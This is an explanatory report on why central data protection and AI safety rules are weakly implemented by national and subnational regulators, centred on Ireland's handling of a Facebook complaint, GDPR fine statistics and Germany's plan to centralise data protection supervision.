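# Implementing central AI safety requirements through weak subnational administrations

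## How central rules reach local agencies

National governments and the European Union write most of the rules on personal data and a growing share of those on artificial intelligence, but state, provincial and municipal bodies do much of the work of carrying them out. Many of those bodies are unable to do it. In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, 452 of the 477 municipalities that answered a 2025 survey by the state's audit court, TCE-RS, had no procedure for reporting a data breach to the national data protection agency. Brazilian law requires them to report any breach that could do people significant harm.

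The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what people do. King's College London's *Reducing policy failure means addressing policy implementation* defines it slightly differently, as the gap between "what we know works" and what gets delivered, which assumes the policy was a good one, though it may not have been. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail: officials carry it out faithfully but it achieves nothing because the theory behind it was wrong, or they never carry it out. Only the second kind of failure is an implementation gap.

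Applicants for a driving licence in Delhi officially had to pass a road test. In a 2004 experiment there, 70 percent of the ordinary applicants who got a licence had hired a fixer, and only 12 percent of the fixers' customers took the test. When the researchers tested those customers, two-thirds could not drive. Delhi's accident figures could not have shown whether road tests reduce accidents, because many licensed drivers had never taken one.

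The central authority is the body that makes a rule, and a subnational administration is any state, provincial, regional or municipal body below it. EU member states are not subnational, but their relationship to the Union is much like that of provinces to a national government, since the Union adopts a regulation and national agencies on national budgets apply most of it. The analogy is imperfect because member states vote on the rules that bind them, raise their own taxes, and can leave. If one of them neglects a regulation, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice but cannot replace the officials responsible, as some national governments can in a province. A member state also has a full national government, so an underfunded regulator there may reflect that government's priorities more than a general shortage of resources.

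### Why central governments rely on local bodies

Sometimes they have no choice. A federal constitution can give the states the job of executing federal law, as Germany's does by default.

Where the centre does have a choice, the usual argument for delegating to local governments is that they know more about local conditions. *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes* (Mookherjee 2023) describes how developing countries spent three decades moving control of public benefits from central bureaucrats to elected local governments. The reasoning was that local officials know which households are poor and have to face them afterwards. Inspection is similar, because an agency has to know that a workshop or clinic exists before it can inspect it.

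Using an existing local office is also cheaper, since it already has a building and staff. Legislators give new duties to existing bodies, including duties for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked at the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Four in five of the bodies it found in charge had mandates older than general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks and are built into many products.

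Using local agencies also makes political consent easier to get, because a state government gives up less by accepting a national rule if its own officials will apply it. The EU has a similar legal principle, subsidiarity, under which the Union acts only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. The principle assumes that the lower level has the means. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several AI governance regimes, points out that subsidiarity no longer works as a way of allocating tasks once the lower bodies lack the resources to use their authority.

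An old objection is that local governments are easier to capture than central ones. The framers of the United States constitution made it, and Mookherjee's review offers modern evidence. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, large landowners limited how many poor people took up a government employment scheme, which kept wages low and labourers dependent. Elsewhere, officials steer benefits to people who vote for them, a practice known as clientelism. Studies in Indonesia and West Bengal found little capture by elites, but Mookherjee concludes that better targeting may require removing local officials from transfer programmes altogether.

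It is uncertain how far that applies to regulation. The centre can use a formula instead of local judgement to decide who receives a cash transfer, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether a hospital guards its records properly. The risk of capture does apply, and is perhaps greater, because the firm being inspected may be the largest employer in town.

### Three roles of a local body

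A local body can meet a central rule as an enforcer, as a regulated party or as an informant.

An enforcer applies the rule to others. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, each member state has a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are on sale. It can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), but companies escape the rule when the enforcer is weak.

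A local agency that is a regulated party has to obey the rule itself. For example, a municipality that runs clinics and schools holds medical records and pupils' files. This makes it a data controller (a "data fiduciary" in Indian law), the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. Its duties are broadly those of a bank or an online shop, and if it is too weak to meet them, a government body is breaking the law.

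An informant tells the centre what is happening, for example through breach reports or the routine returns that provinces file with ministries. Pritchett saw this role fail in Indonesia when he was checking for the World Bank whether subsidised rice was reaching the households on the official list. Officials at state, district and local level all assured him that it was. In the village, it took him about fifteen minutes to learn that the village head was spreading the rice among many more people. When asked why they had kept saying otherwise, one official answered that no visitor from the Bank had shown any interest in the truth until then. The centre had given nobody a reason to correct the false reports.

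These distinctions matter for the data protection laws of India, Brazil and Indonesia because all three, on paper, put a central body in charge of enforcement. No Indian state or Brazilian municipality is responsible for fining companies under them. Local weakness matters mostly because local governments hold enormous amounts of personal data, handle it badly, and do not tell the centre when something goes wrong. A municipality that suffers a breach is in an awkward position because it has to report its own failure to the agency that can penalise it.

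### Capacity and will

Administrative capacity is what an agency needs to do its task. *Institutional Capacity for Policy Implementation* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides it into organisational parts (personnel, money, information systems, management) and governance parts (transparency, independence, accountability). For agencies that deal with data and AI, a slightly different list is more useful: staff, technical skill, money, legal powers and independence.

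Staff numbers and skill deserve separate entries because an office can have ten lawyers and nobody who can read a server log. Agencies also take skilled people from one another. Brussels and the member states are building their AI oversight at the same time, and according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they compete for the same scarce experts.

The World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity*, a summary of the framework by Kim and colleagues, warns that late budget allocations can undermine even a well-funded programme. An agency also needs legal powers, because people, skill and money are not enough without them. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings. Independence means protection from undue political or private influence, and an agency needs it most when it supervises the government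 that funds it.

Capacity depends more on the agency than on the country. In survey data from 2016 to 2019, the share of staff recruited through interviews ranged from 0 to 30 percent across Brazilian public institutions, and from none to nearly all across Ethiopian ones. Recruitment by interview is a crude indicator of capacity, but differences this large make a national average a poor guide to the agency that must implement a rule.

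An agency that has the capacity to enforce a rule may still not do so. Williams, in *Beyond state capacity*, describes capacity as hypothetical potential, and what bureaucracies do usually differs from it because of internal information and incentive problems. Mookherjee's local officials, for example, know exactly who is poor but give the benefit to someone else. *Building State Capability* instead counts motivation as part of capability. That makes sense if the only question is whether the rule takes effect. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because training will not change an office that prefers not to enforce, nor will threats help where there are no inspectors.

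The Delhi licence office shows how one can sometimes tell the two apart. Of the applicants who came without a fixer, 94 percent took the road test, and two-thirds of those failed. So the office had examiners and the authority to fail people, but applicants could avoid the test by paying a fixer.

The will to carry out a reform can also exist at the top of an organisation but not further down. Researchers tested several police reforms in the Indian state of Rajasthan with the support of the officer in formal command. For some of the reforms, including changes to duty schedules, nobody carried out the order, so the police assigned to the reform did exactly what the comparison group did.

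In practice, unwillingness and lack of capacity can be hard to tell apart. A government that dislikes a rule can underfund the agency that enforces it, which from outside looks like a lack of capacity. The agency's staff may be willing to enforce the rule even when the finance ministry is not.

### Form without function

Governments can also give an agency a name, a building and a statute and still get very little from it. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry, a term they take from the sociology of organisations. An organisation needs legitimacy to keep its funding. It can earn that legitimacy through results or by copying the outward features of organisations that get results. Copying is easier and often satisfies donors and ministries just as well.

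After the violence of the early 2000s in the Solomon Islands, an international mission paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse and jail. The court sat twice in the building's first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, the central government launched a programme in 2001 to help the states improve primary schools, after a survey found 48 percent of rural teachers absent in the states it covered. Budgets and training expanded and enrolment rose, but when the surveyors returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent. The later book adds Uganda, whose anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100 in one rating while the country had the widest measured gap between law and practice.

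These cases were chosen to make a point, and the cross-country comparisons rely on subjective ratings of government performance. There is good evidence that mimicry happens and can last for decades, but weaker evidence on how common it is or how much of any given failure it explains.

A related problem is premature load bearing, in which donors and governments give a young organisation that looks complete tasks that are still too complex for it. When it fails, officials and citizens become more cynical about the next attempt. *Building State Capability* recommends treating state capability as scarce and using it where it matters most. For a new data protection agency, that would mean a short list of duties.

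In AI regulation, a version of this problem already appears in the legal texts, before any agency has to implement them. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law, and having provisions does not mean that any agency could carry them out.

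### What frontier AI duties require

Frontier AI duties are legal obligations on the developers of the most capable models. They fall on developers because a model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them. Someone who inspects a single product may never see those capabilities.

The EU's AI Act works in two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers risks that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the Union market and can spread at scale,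 for instance to public health or security. Providers of such models must also, in the Commission's list and the summary in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024):

- notify the Commission that they have such a model;
- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess the systemic risks it could pose and reduce them;
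- keep track of serious incidents, report them and deal with them;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission enforces these duties itself. In the United States, individual states have passed the comparable laws. California's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

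The duty to evaluate a model is the rarest. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that imposes it on developers in binding law. It is also hard to supervise, because to judge whether a company's adversarial testing was any good, an agency needs staff who could have done the testing themselves. By contrast, almost any office can receive and file a published safety framework.

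## European Union: cross-border data protection cases and the Irish regulator

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, leaves it to the member states to supervise how companies handle personal data. Each member state funds its own data protection authority, a public body that takes complaints, investigates organisations and can fine them.

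The GDPR gives each cross-border case to a lead authority, the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This arrangement, which lawyers call the one-stop shop, spares companies a separate inquiry in every country. Most of the large American technology companies, as well as TikTok, have their EU head offices in Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission in Dublin leads the cases against them.

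A weak provincial inspectorate mostly harms its own province. But if the Irish authority is slow or lenient, Facebook users in Austria and Portugal also lose protection, and they have no vote on the Irish government, which sets the authority's budget.

### A complaint against Facebook

In April 2018 Facebook rewrote its terms of service to prepare for the GDPR. Users had to accept the new terms by 25 May or delete their accounts. One user, whom the official record identifies only as L.B., complained that this was forced consent. The Vienna campaign group noyb argued her case.

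The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as the person's consent or the company's need for the data to perform a contract with that person. Anyone who accepted Facebook's terms entered into a contract, and the terms described a personalised service that included targeted advertisements. If that contract was a sufficient basis, Facebook could use people's data for advertising without asking for consent. L.B. also objected that Facebook's privacy policy listed all six legal bases in the law without linking any of them to a particular use.

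The Austrian authority forwarded the complaint to Dublin on 30 May 2018, according to the Data Protection Commission's (2023) decision. The Irish inquiry began on 20 August. In a cross-border case, the lead authority investigates, shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned and sends them a draft decision. The Irish commissioner also gave Facebook and L.B.'s representative an earlier draft to comment on.

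The other authorities can object to the draft if they give reasons. If the lead authority accepts the objections, it circulates a revised draft. If it rejects them, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities sit together, and the Board's ruling binds the lead authority. The Irish regulator rejected some of the objections to its Facebook draft and referred the dispute to the Board on 25 July 2022, according to court documents on the legal database Lexploria.

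On 5 December 2022, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) ruled on the Irish regulator's draft decision about Facebook. The draft had not found that Facebook lacked a legal basis for its advertising, and the Board told the regulator to add that finding. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Binding Decision 3/2022 on Meta Ireland's Facebook behavioural advertising processing*, the regulator also had to order changes to Facebook's terms and data policy and investigate the company's use of sensitive data for advertising. The EDPB (2022) announced the ruling together with two others, on Instagram and WhatsApp. The Irish regulator issued its final Facebook decision on 31 December.

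The Irish authority then sued the Board, arguing that it had exceeded its powers. It asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul parts of all three rulings. The court dismissed the actions on 29 January 2025. The judges held that the Board can order a lead authority to investigate more thoroughly if its first analysis has gaps, according to The Brussels Times' *Personal data*. They relied on the EU legislator's intent, according to heise online's *EU court backs EU data protectors over Irish regulator*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has brought its own action against the Facebook ruling, which was still pending when the Board published its latest annual report, *Clarity in action*, in April 2026.

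| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From Austria's referral to the start of the Irish inquiry | 30 May to 20 August 2018 | 82 days |
| Investigation, draft decision and objections | 20 August 2018 to 25 July 2022 | 3 years 11 months |
| Dispute resolution by the Board | 25 July to 5 December 2022 | 4 months |
| Final Irish decision | 5 to 31 December 2022 | 26 days |
| Irish authority's action against the Board | 2023 to 29 January 2025 | about 2 years |
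| Meta's action against the Board | 2023 onwards | pending in April 2026 |

The complaint took four years and seven months from the Austrian referral to the final Irish decision. About 86 percent of that time passed between the opening of the inquiry and the referral to the Board, a period that included correspondence with the other authorities about the draft as well as the Irish investigation. The Board's own part was short.

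L.B. had only a small role in the later stages. Unlike Meta, she did not receive the other authorities' objections and could not comment on them. When she asked for access to the file, the Board refused, saying its ruling had not harmed her. The General Court ruled in her favour in July 2025, and the Commission has appealed.

The ruling did not end the dispute over Meta's advertising either. The GDPR's urgency procedure lets any authority act on its own territory for up to three months and then ask the Board to order final measures. The Board ordered such measures against Meta's behavioural advertising in 2023. *Meta Platforms asks EU court to annul 'urgent' decision* (Newman, 2026) reported that Meta asked EU judges to annul that order at a hearing on 5 March 2026.

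For years it was unclear whether a company could challenge the Board directly. After a 2021 ruling by the Board, the Irish regulator raised WhatsApp's fine to €225 million. WhatsApp challenged the ruling, but the General Court refused to hear the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) and sent the case back to the General Court. As of February 2026, no EU court had decided whether the Board's ruling was right. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, expects the judgment to clear the way for Meta's other pending actions.

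Few cases require a binding ruling from the EDPB. It counted 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and 572 final decisions in 2025, and issued no binding rulings that year. The Irish authority often brokers a settlement between the company and the complainant. It reported 163 of these settlements to its counterparts in 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The largest companies learn what the law requires of them through the rare cases that are contested.

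### Staff and money

In a 2022 survey by the Board, 77 percent of the authorities reported too little money and 87 percent too few staff. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied how such shortages affect authorities' work. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) draws on 70 interviews held in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. In most authorities, researchers spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of international cooperation and an official who handled complaints or investigations.

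The interviewees' main difficulty was the GDPR's requirement that an authority handle every complaint within a reasonable time, including petty and repetitive ones. An understaffed authority therefore assigns its staff to complaints and gives up work that has no enforceable deadline. Some interviewees said their authority could not open investigations on its own initiative, even where it suspected a risk. This matters most for uses of data that people do not know about, because nobody complains about them.

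Authorities also struggle to hire. They compete with private companies for lawyers and IT specialists, and in some countries must recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. A few interviewees saw a threat to independence where a ministry that runs large databases also approves the authority's budget. Others said that companies and public bodies increasingly challenge the authorities' decisions in court, which takes more staff time.

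Agency leaders have an interest in telling interviewers that their agencies need more money, and neither the survey nor the interviews measured how much work an adequately funded authority would do. Still, FRA had reported similar gaps in 2010 and 2014, before the GDPR. Budgets rose when the GDPR arrived, but the authorities also took on more tasks.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.12 million in funding for that year, about €1 million more than in 2024. New cases rose by 45 percent in 2025, to 16,160. The Commission attributes some of the extra work to people using AI tools to write their complaints, which produces more documents and sometimes invalid requests. Of the new cases, 3,385 went on to formal complaint handling. The Commission concluded 2,569 complaints, most of them from earlier years, so the backlog grew by about 800.

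The Irish authority asked for €39.8 million for 2026, an increase of more than a third, and the government promised an extra €3 million. According to records in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025), the authority had pointed out that the European Commission had 270 staff and a €55 million budget for the Digital Services Act alone, which covers online platforms. The authority had about 280 people and half that money for all its work. It had left parts of earlier budgets unspent, which weakened its case, though it blamed some of the slow hiring on the government, whose Department of Public Expenditure had ordered it to stop recruiting for four to six weeks.

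The Board itself is small, with a budget of €8.8 million and a secretariat of 47 people in 2025, including support staff at a sister body. With these resources it organised more than 500 meetings, drafted opinions and defended itself in 15 court cases. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the secretariat, said that current staffing no longer matches the workload and that she should have asked for more staff in 2018.

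The Board helps authorities that cannot hire their own specialists through its Support Pool of Experts, which pays outsiders for particular projects. In 2025 it published the results of seven projects and started nine more. The published work included a method for assessing privacy risks in large language models, training courses on AI security and a new version of a tool that checks whether websites comply with the law. Fifty participants from 24 countries attended a separate training camp on auditing AI systems.

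It makes sense to pay for shared tools centrally, since 27 agencies would otherwise each have to build their own. The Board's expert pool helps less with live investigations, where someone has to read the company's documents, question its engineers and defend the findings in court. It can also be slow. Kris Shrishak, an outside expert, finished a report on supervising AI algorithms in March 2024, and the Board published it in January 2025.

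### Fines in 2025

The EDPB's annual report has a table of the fines that authorities imposed in 2025 in the 27 member states and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the GDPR. The sentence above the table gives the total as €1,145,760,374, and the trade press also reports about €1.146 billion, but the rows add up to €1,160,958,216. The difference of €15.2 million is close to Poland's total of €15.3 million, so the lower figure may date from before Poland sent its numbers. The shares below use the higher total. Ireland's share would be 0.6 percentage points larger with the lower one.

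| Country | Number of fines | Total (€ million) | Share of total | Average fine (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | 530.8 | 45.7% | 132,693,000 |
| France | 84 | 486.9 | 41.9% | 5,796,000 |
| Germany | 499 | 48.1 | 4.1% | 96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | 45.2 | 3.9% | 140,000 |
| Poland | 32 | 15.3 | 1.3% | 479,000 |
| Italy | 190 | 15.0 | 1.3% | 79,000 |
| 24 other countries | 1,028 | 19.7 | 1.7% | 19,000 |

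Ireland and France together account for almost 88 percent of the money and about 4 percent of the fines. Slovakia imposed the most fines, 542, but they came to less than €470,000, or about €865 each. (The German row combines the federal authority with those of the states, which supervise most private companies there.)

A single fine of €530 million against TikTok, for sending European users' data to China, makes up 99.9 percent of the Irish total. Without it, Ireland would have imposed €773,000 in fines, slightly less than Bulgaria. Ireland could fine TikTok because the company has its EU headquarters there, and the fine was so large partly because the GDPR ties the maximum to a company's worldwide turnover. Ireland's high total therefore doesn't mean that it has the strictest authority in Europe or the least law-abiding companies.

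Total fines also jump from year to year for reasons unrelated to compliance. Italy imposed €15 million in the whole of 2025. In November 2026 its authority fined Meta's Irish company €805 million, about 54 times that total, over the Facebook app's access to photo galleries on Android phones. The Italian authority decided the case itself rather than through the Irish regulator. Rijo (2026) explains in *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows* that Meta can close the case by obeying the authority's orders and paying half the fine.

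The table shows the fines authorities imposed, not what companies paid. In Ireland, a fine goes to the treasury only after a court has confirmed it. The Danish row contains two fines totalling €13,300, but the same annual report describes a Danish case in which a higher court raised a furniture company's fine from about €13,300 to about €200,700.

Even a perfect table of fines would be a poor measure of compliance, because authorities can only fine the violations they find. A country would report few fines if every company obeyed the law, but also if its authority never investigated. The table also omits reprimands, settlements and orders to stop using data, and an order can cost a company far more than a fine if its business depends on the data.

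The authorities' joint survey on the right to erasure came closer to measuring compliance. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle requests to delete personal data. The 764 organisations that responded included small firms and public bodies that may never have been the subject of a complaint. However, the organisations reported on their own practices, and those that handled requests badly had reason not to reply.

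### Two readings of Ireland's record

Critics accuse the Irish authority of delay and leniency. It has acknowledged "intense scrutiny" from other member states and members of the European Parliament, and in its request for more money it complained of an unfair "narrative" that it had been soft on large technology companies.

The Facebook case supports the charge of delay. Many of the Data Protection Commission's cases are large and complicated, as it usually says in its defence, but its decision on L.B.'s complaint described the essential facts as "simple and not in dispute" and said that only their legal assessment remained. The investigation still took almost four years. Some of that time is understandable, because the legal question was new and much depended on it, but an investigation with few facts to establish should not take so long.

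The one-stop shop does not explain all of the delay. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 for its use of facial matching. The case took from July 2021 to June 2025, even though it was domestic and no foreign authority could object to a draft. Long cases are common elsewhere too. In the EDPB's selection of national decisions, France took just over three years to fine a software company €1 million for a data breach, while Estonia dealt with a pharmaceutical wholesaler's security failures in about a year and a half. Because the EDPB chose these examples and the cases differ in difficulty, they cannot show whether the Irish regulator is slower than average.

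Critics who consider the Irish regulator lenient can point to the Board's interventions. The Board made the regulator find a violation that was missing from its Facebook draft, and WhatsApp's fine rose after the Board stepped in. The Board's list of court cases from 2025 covers seven of its ordinary binding rulings, all concerning companies for which Ireland is the lead authority. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because the companies that can afford to sue the Board are likely to be large platforms, most of which are in Ireland.

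The Irish commissioner may also have written the Facebook draft in good faith, reading the law differently from other authorities. The courts have not yet settled who was right, and if the General Court rules for Meta on the legal basis, the draft will look much better. The Irish authority's decision to go to court over an instruction to investigate further is harder to defend. It could reasonably argue that a lead authority should control the scope of its own inquiries, but it spent two years and part of a tight budget on a dispute over whether it had to do more work.

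The authority defends its record by citing its fines, which came to €4.04 billion between May 2018 and the end of 2025. In 2024 it imposed €652 million, including €310 million on LinkedIn and €251 million on Meta, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. These fines show that it does act against large companies. But the €4.04 billion total partly reflects the size of the companies in Ireland, and is partly the result of the Board making the authority go further than it had planned, so critics can also cite some of the fines as evidence for their case.

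The TikTok case is better evidence that things have changed. The Irish regulator's fine was one of the largest in its history, and it also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers to China unless the company brought them into line with the law. The other authorities agreed to the decision, so the Board did not have to intervene. The decision does not seem lenient, though the inquiry still took three years and seven months. The regulator's views may have moved towards those of its counterparts, or after several defeats it may now write drafts that they will accept, but the result for TikTok users is the same either way.

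The record up to 2022 suggests that the Irish regulator was short of both capacity and will, while the more recent record points mainly to a shortage of capacity. Its fine against a government department weakens the suspicion that it fears the state that funds it. But the government gave it less than a third of the funding increase it had requested, while complaints were rising quickly. Ireland pays to supervise these companies for the whole Union, and most of the benefits go to people elsewhere, so even a well-meaning finance ministry has a reason to spend too little.

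### New rules from April 2027

The EU has responded with a procedural law, Regulation 2025/2518, which entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027. It covers cross-border complaints lodged and cross-border investigations opened after that date. It does not cover purely domestic cases, according to the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*.

The GDPR created a common procedure between national authorities but left each country to set its own rules for procedure within them. Authorities therefore differed in which complaints they accepted and how they handled them. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes many of the delays to these differences. Pingen's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (2026) describes the new regulation's common criteria for whether a complaint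 is admissible. Under these criteria, an authority in one country should no longer turn away a complaint that another has accepted.

The reform also introduces deadlines for completing investigations and a way to resolve some complaints early, according to MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* (2025). The deadlines apply to the stage that took up most of the time in L.B.'s case. The Board's part of the procedure was already comparatively quick, so dealing only with disputes between authorities would have achieved little.

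Early resolution will suit many complaints. The most common complaint in Ireland is that an organisation has not given people a copy of their own data, and someone who gets the copy usually has what they wanted. Early resolution suits a case like L.B.'s less well. Facebook might have satisfied one user with an individual arrangement, but the hundreds of millions of others who had accepted the same terms would not have learned whether those terms were lawful.

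The new deadlines do not come with more staff. An authority that already neglects its own investigations to keep up with complaints may meet the deadlines by neglecting those investigations further, or by investigating less thoroughly. Less thorough investigations would lead to more objections from other authorities and more defeats in court. Common procedures should save some work, because officials will argue less about admissibility and who may see which documents. Whether they save enough depends on national budgets, which the Union does not control.

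The new deadlines will not help people who are already waiting. noyb's website lists 890 cases before authorities in various countries, and 408 of them are pending. Any cross-border complaints among the pending cases will continue under the old procedure.

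## Germany: one data protection law, separate regulators in every state

Most EU countries have one general data protection authority, but Germany has eighteen, all of which apply the GDPR. The sixteen states apply EU law, as they do federal law, unless the federal government takes over a particular task, and it has mostly not done so for data protection in companies. It now plans to take over that task, but in the same year it refused the state governments' request to take over some of their duties under the AI Act.

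### Who supervises whom

Each state has an authority that supervises the companies based there and the state's own ministries, police, schools and municipalities, except Bavaria, which splits the work between two. The state commissioner, BayLfD, has supervised public bodies since 1978. Its *Veröffentlichung des 35. Tätigkeitsberichts 2025* (2026) puts their number at several thousand, including hospitals, prisons and district chimney sweeps. A second office, BayLDA, supervises companies and publishes *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an online guide to AI and data protection.

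The federal commissioner (BfDI) has 430 posts and supervises federal bodies. The only companies it supervises are telecommunications and postal firms (Cornelißen 2026, *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*).

All eighteen authorities meet in the Datenschutzkonferenz (data protection conference), which publishes joint guidance and resolutions that do not bind its members. A state authority that disagrees with a resolution can decide its own cases differently, and only a court can correct those decisions.

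### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

When ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so it had no lead authority there. Every national authority could act on its own territory, and in Germany that meant every state authority. In April 2023 several of them, including those of Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate and Schleswig-Holstein, sent OpenAI questions that they had coordinated through the conference's AI task force. They asked about the legal basis for using personal data in training and about the protection of children.

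The GDPR allows an authority to demand information from a company and, if it finds a violation, to ban the use of the data. The German authorities demanded information from OpenAI. Italy's authority had already imposed a ban at the end of March, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks while it made changes.

In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its main EU establishment, and Ireland's data protection authority took over as lead regulator. By then the German authorities had been questioning OpenAI for ten months without imposing a ban or a fine. They had coordinated well enough that OpenAI did not face a different questionnaire from every state. But a ban is much harder to agree on than a list of questions, and no single German office was responsible for deciding.

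The Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, moved faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a popular chatbot app. She concluded that it was sending German users' data to China without showing that the data had adequate protection there. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to meet the legal requirements for these transfers, stop them or withdraw its app from German app stores, but it did none of these.

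A fine would have been hard to collect from a company in Hangzhou. On 27 June, 52 days after her request, Kamp instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. She had consulted the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen.

Such a report obliges a platform to examine the content and decide what to do, but does not require the platform to remove it. The Berlin authority had therefore left the decision to two American companies. Even if they removed the app, people could still use DeepSeek's website. One state office had acted for the whole country within two months, but it had no direct way to make a foreign developer comply.

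### Disagreement over Microsoft's office software

In September 2020 the conference voted nine to eight to endorse an assessment by one of its working groups that Microsoft's contract terms did not allow lawful use of Office 365. The authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and Saarland and both Bavarian authorities then publicly criticised the assessment as too sweeping.

In November 2022 the conference found that organisations still could not show that their use of the software, by then called Microsoft 365, was lawful. In November 2025, after talks with Microsoft, Hesse's commissioner concluded that companies and public bodies in Hesse could use it lawfully if they took certain precautions. Microsoft had changed its terms in the meantime, which partly explains the different conclusion. In 2020, however, the authorities had disagreed over the same documents.

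A company normally deals only with the authority in the state where it has its German head office, but its customers answer to the authorities in their own states. One regulator's approval is of little use to a software developer if schools in the next state are afraid to buy the product.

### The plan to centralise supervision of companies

On 2 December 2026 the federal cabinet adopted a plan to move the supervision of business to the federal commissioner "as completely as possible". The plan is a two-page paper from the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, which Dachwitz (2026) published in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. It is not yet a bill. The government has announced a reform of the Federal Data Protection Act for 2027, and the states remain in charge until parliament passes it.

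The government's argument is mainly about consistency. Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* promises companies relief through more uniform law, and the news report *Datenschutz für Unternehmen* gives the states' differing interpretations and the effort of coordination as reasons for the change. In a survey by the industry association Bitkom, reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirtschaft fordert radikale Datenschutz-Reform* (2026), many businesses say that bureaucracy and legal uncertainty hold them back. Such surveys are good evidence that companies are frustrated, but they don't measure how often regulators disagree. Some of the frustration is presumably with the GDPR itself, which a new regulator would still have to apply.

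For AI, pooling skills is a better argument. A small state authority may need a language model specialist only a few times a year, too rarely to justify hiring one. A federal authority could employ a team and use it on every case.

That depends on money, but the paper makes the whole plan subject to funding and gives no figure for extra staff. The state commissioners have estimated that the federal authority would need about 900 posts. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, then federal commissioner, put the increase at between the high double digits and the low hundreds.

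The states' figure implies 470 extra posts, or about 29 for each state whose work the federal authority would take over. The range around that average is large, since North Rhine-Westphalia has about 18 million inhabitants and Bremen about 700,000. Both estimates come from people with a stake in whether the work is centralised, which looks expensive if the estimate is high and easy if it is low. If the federal authority gets too few posts, companies will have a more consistent regulator that checks them less often. Dachwitz reports that in Germany too, complaints already leave the authorities little time for inspections of their own.

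The state commissioners call the plan legally untenable and costly, and expect considerable legal uncertainty during the changeover. The government intends to rely on federal powers over economic and labour law, among others, and believes it does not need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit. The Bundesrat has already adopted a different reform proposal. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* endorses that proposal and another set of ideas, the "Stuttgarter Impulse". The government could also have left supervision with the states and made individual authorities responsible for particular subjects, which would have pooled some expertise without transferring power.

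The states would still supervise their own public bodies and the "non-commercial" private sector, such as clubs, but the legal definition of a commercial business is unclear in some cases. German trade law, for example, does not count doctors and lawyers in private practice as commercial businesses. The reform is meant to end uncertainty, but it could initially cause disputes about who supervises practices like these.

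Closeness to the people and organisations involved is a weaker argument for state supervision of companies than of public bodies. The BayLfD describes public-sector supervision as mostly tailored work, because police, schools and hospitals each have their own law, much of it specific to the state. But the states would keep that work under the plan. For businesses, the paper allows the federal authority to open branch offices if it turns out to need local contacts.

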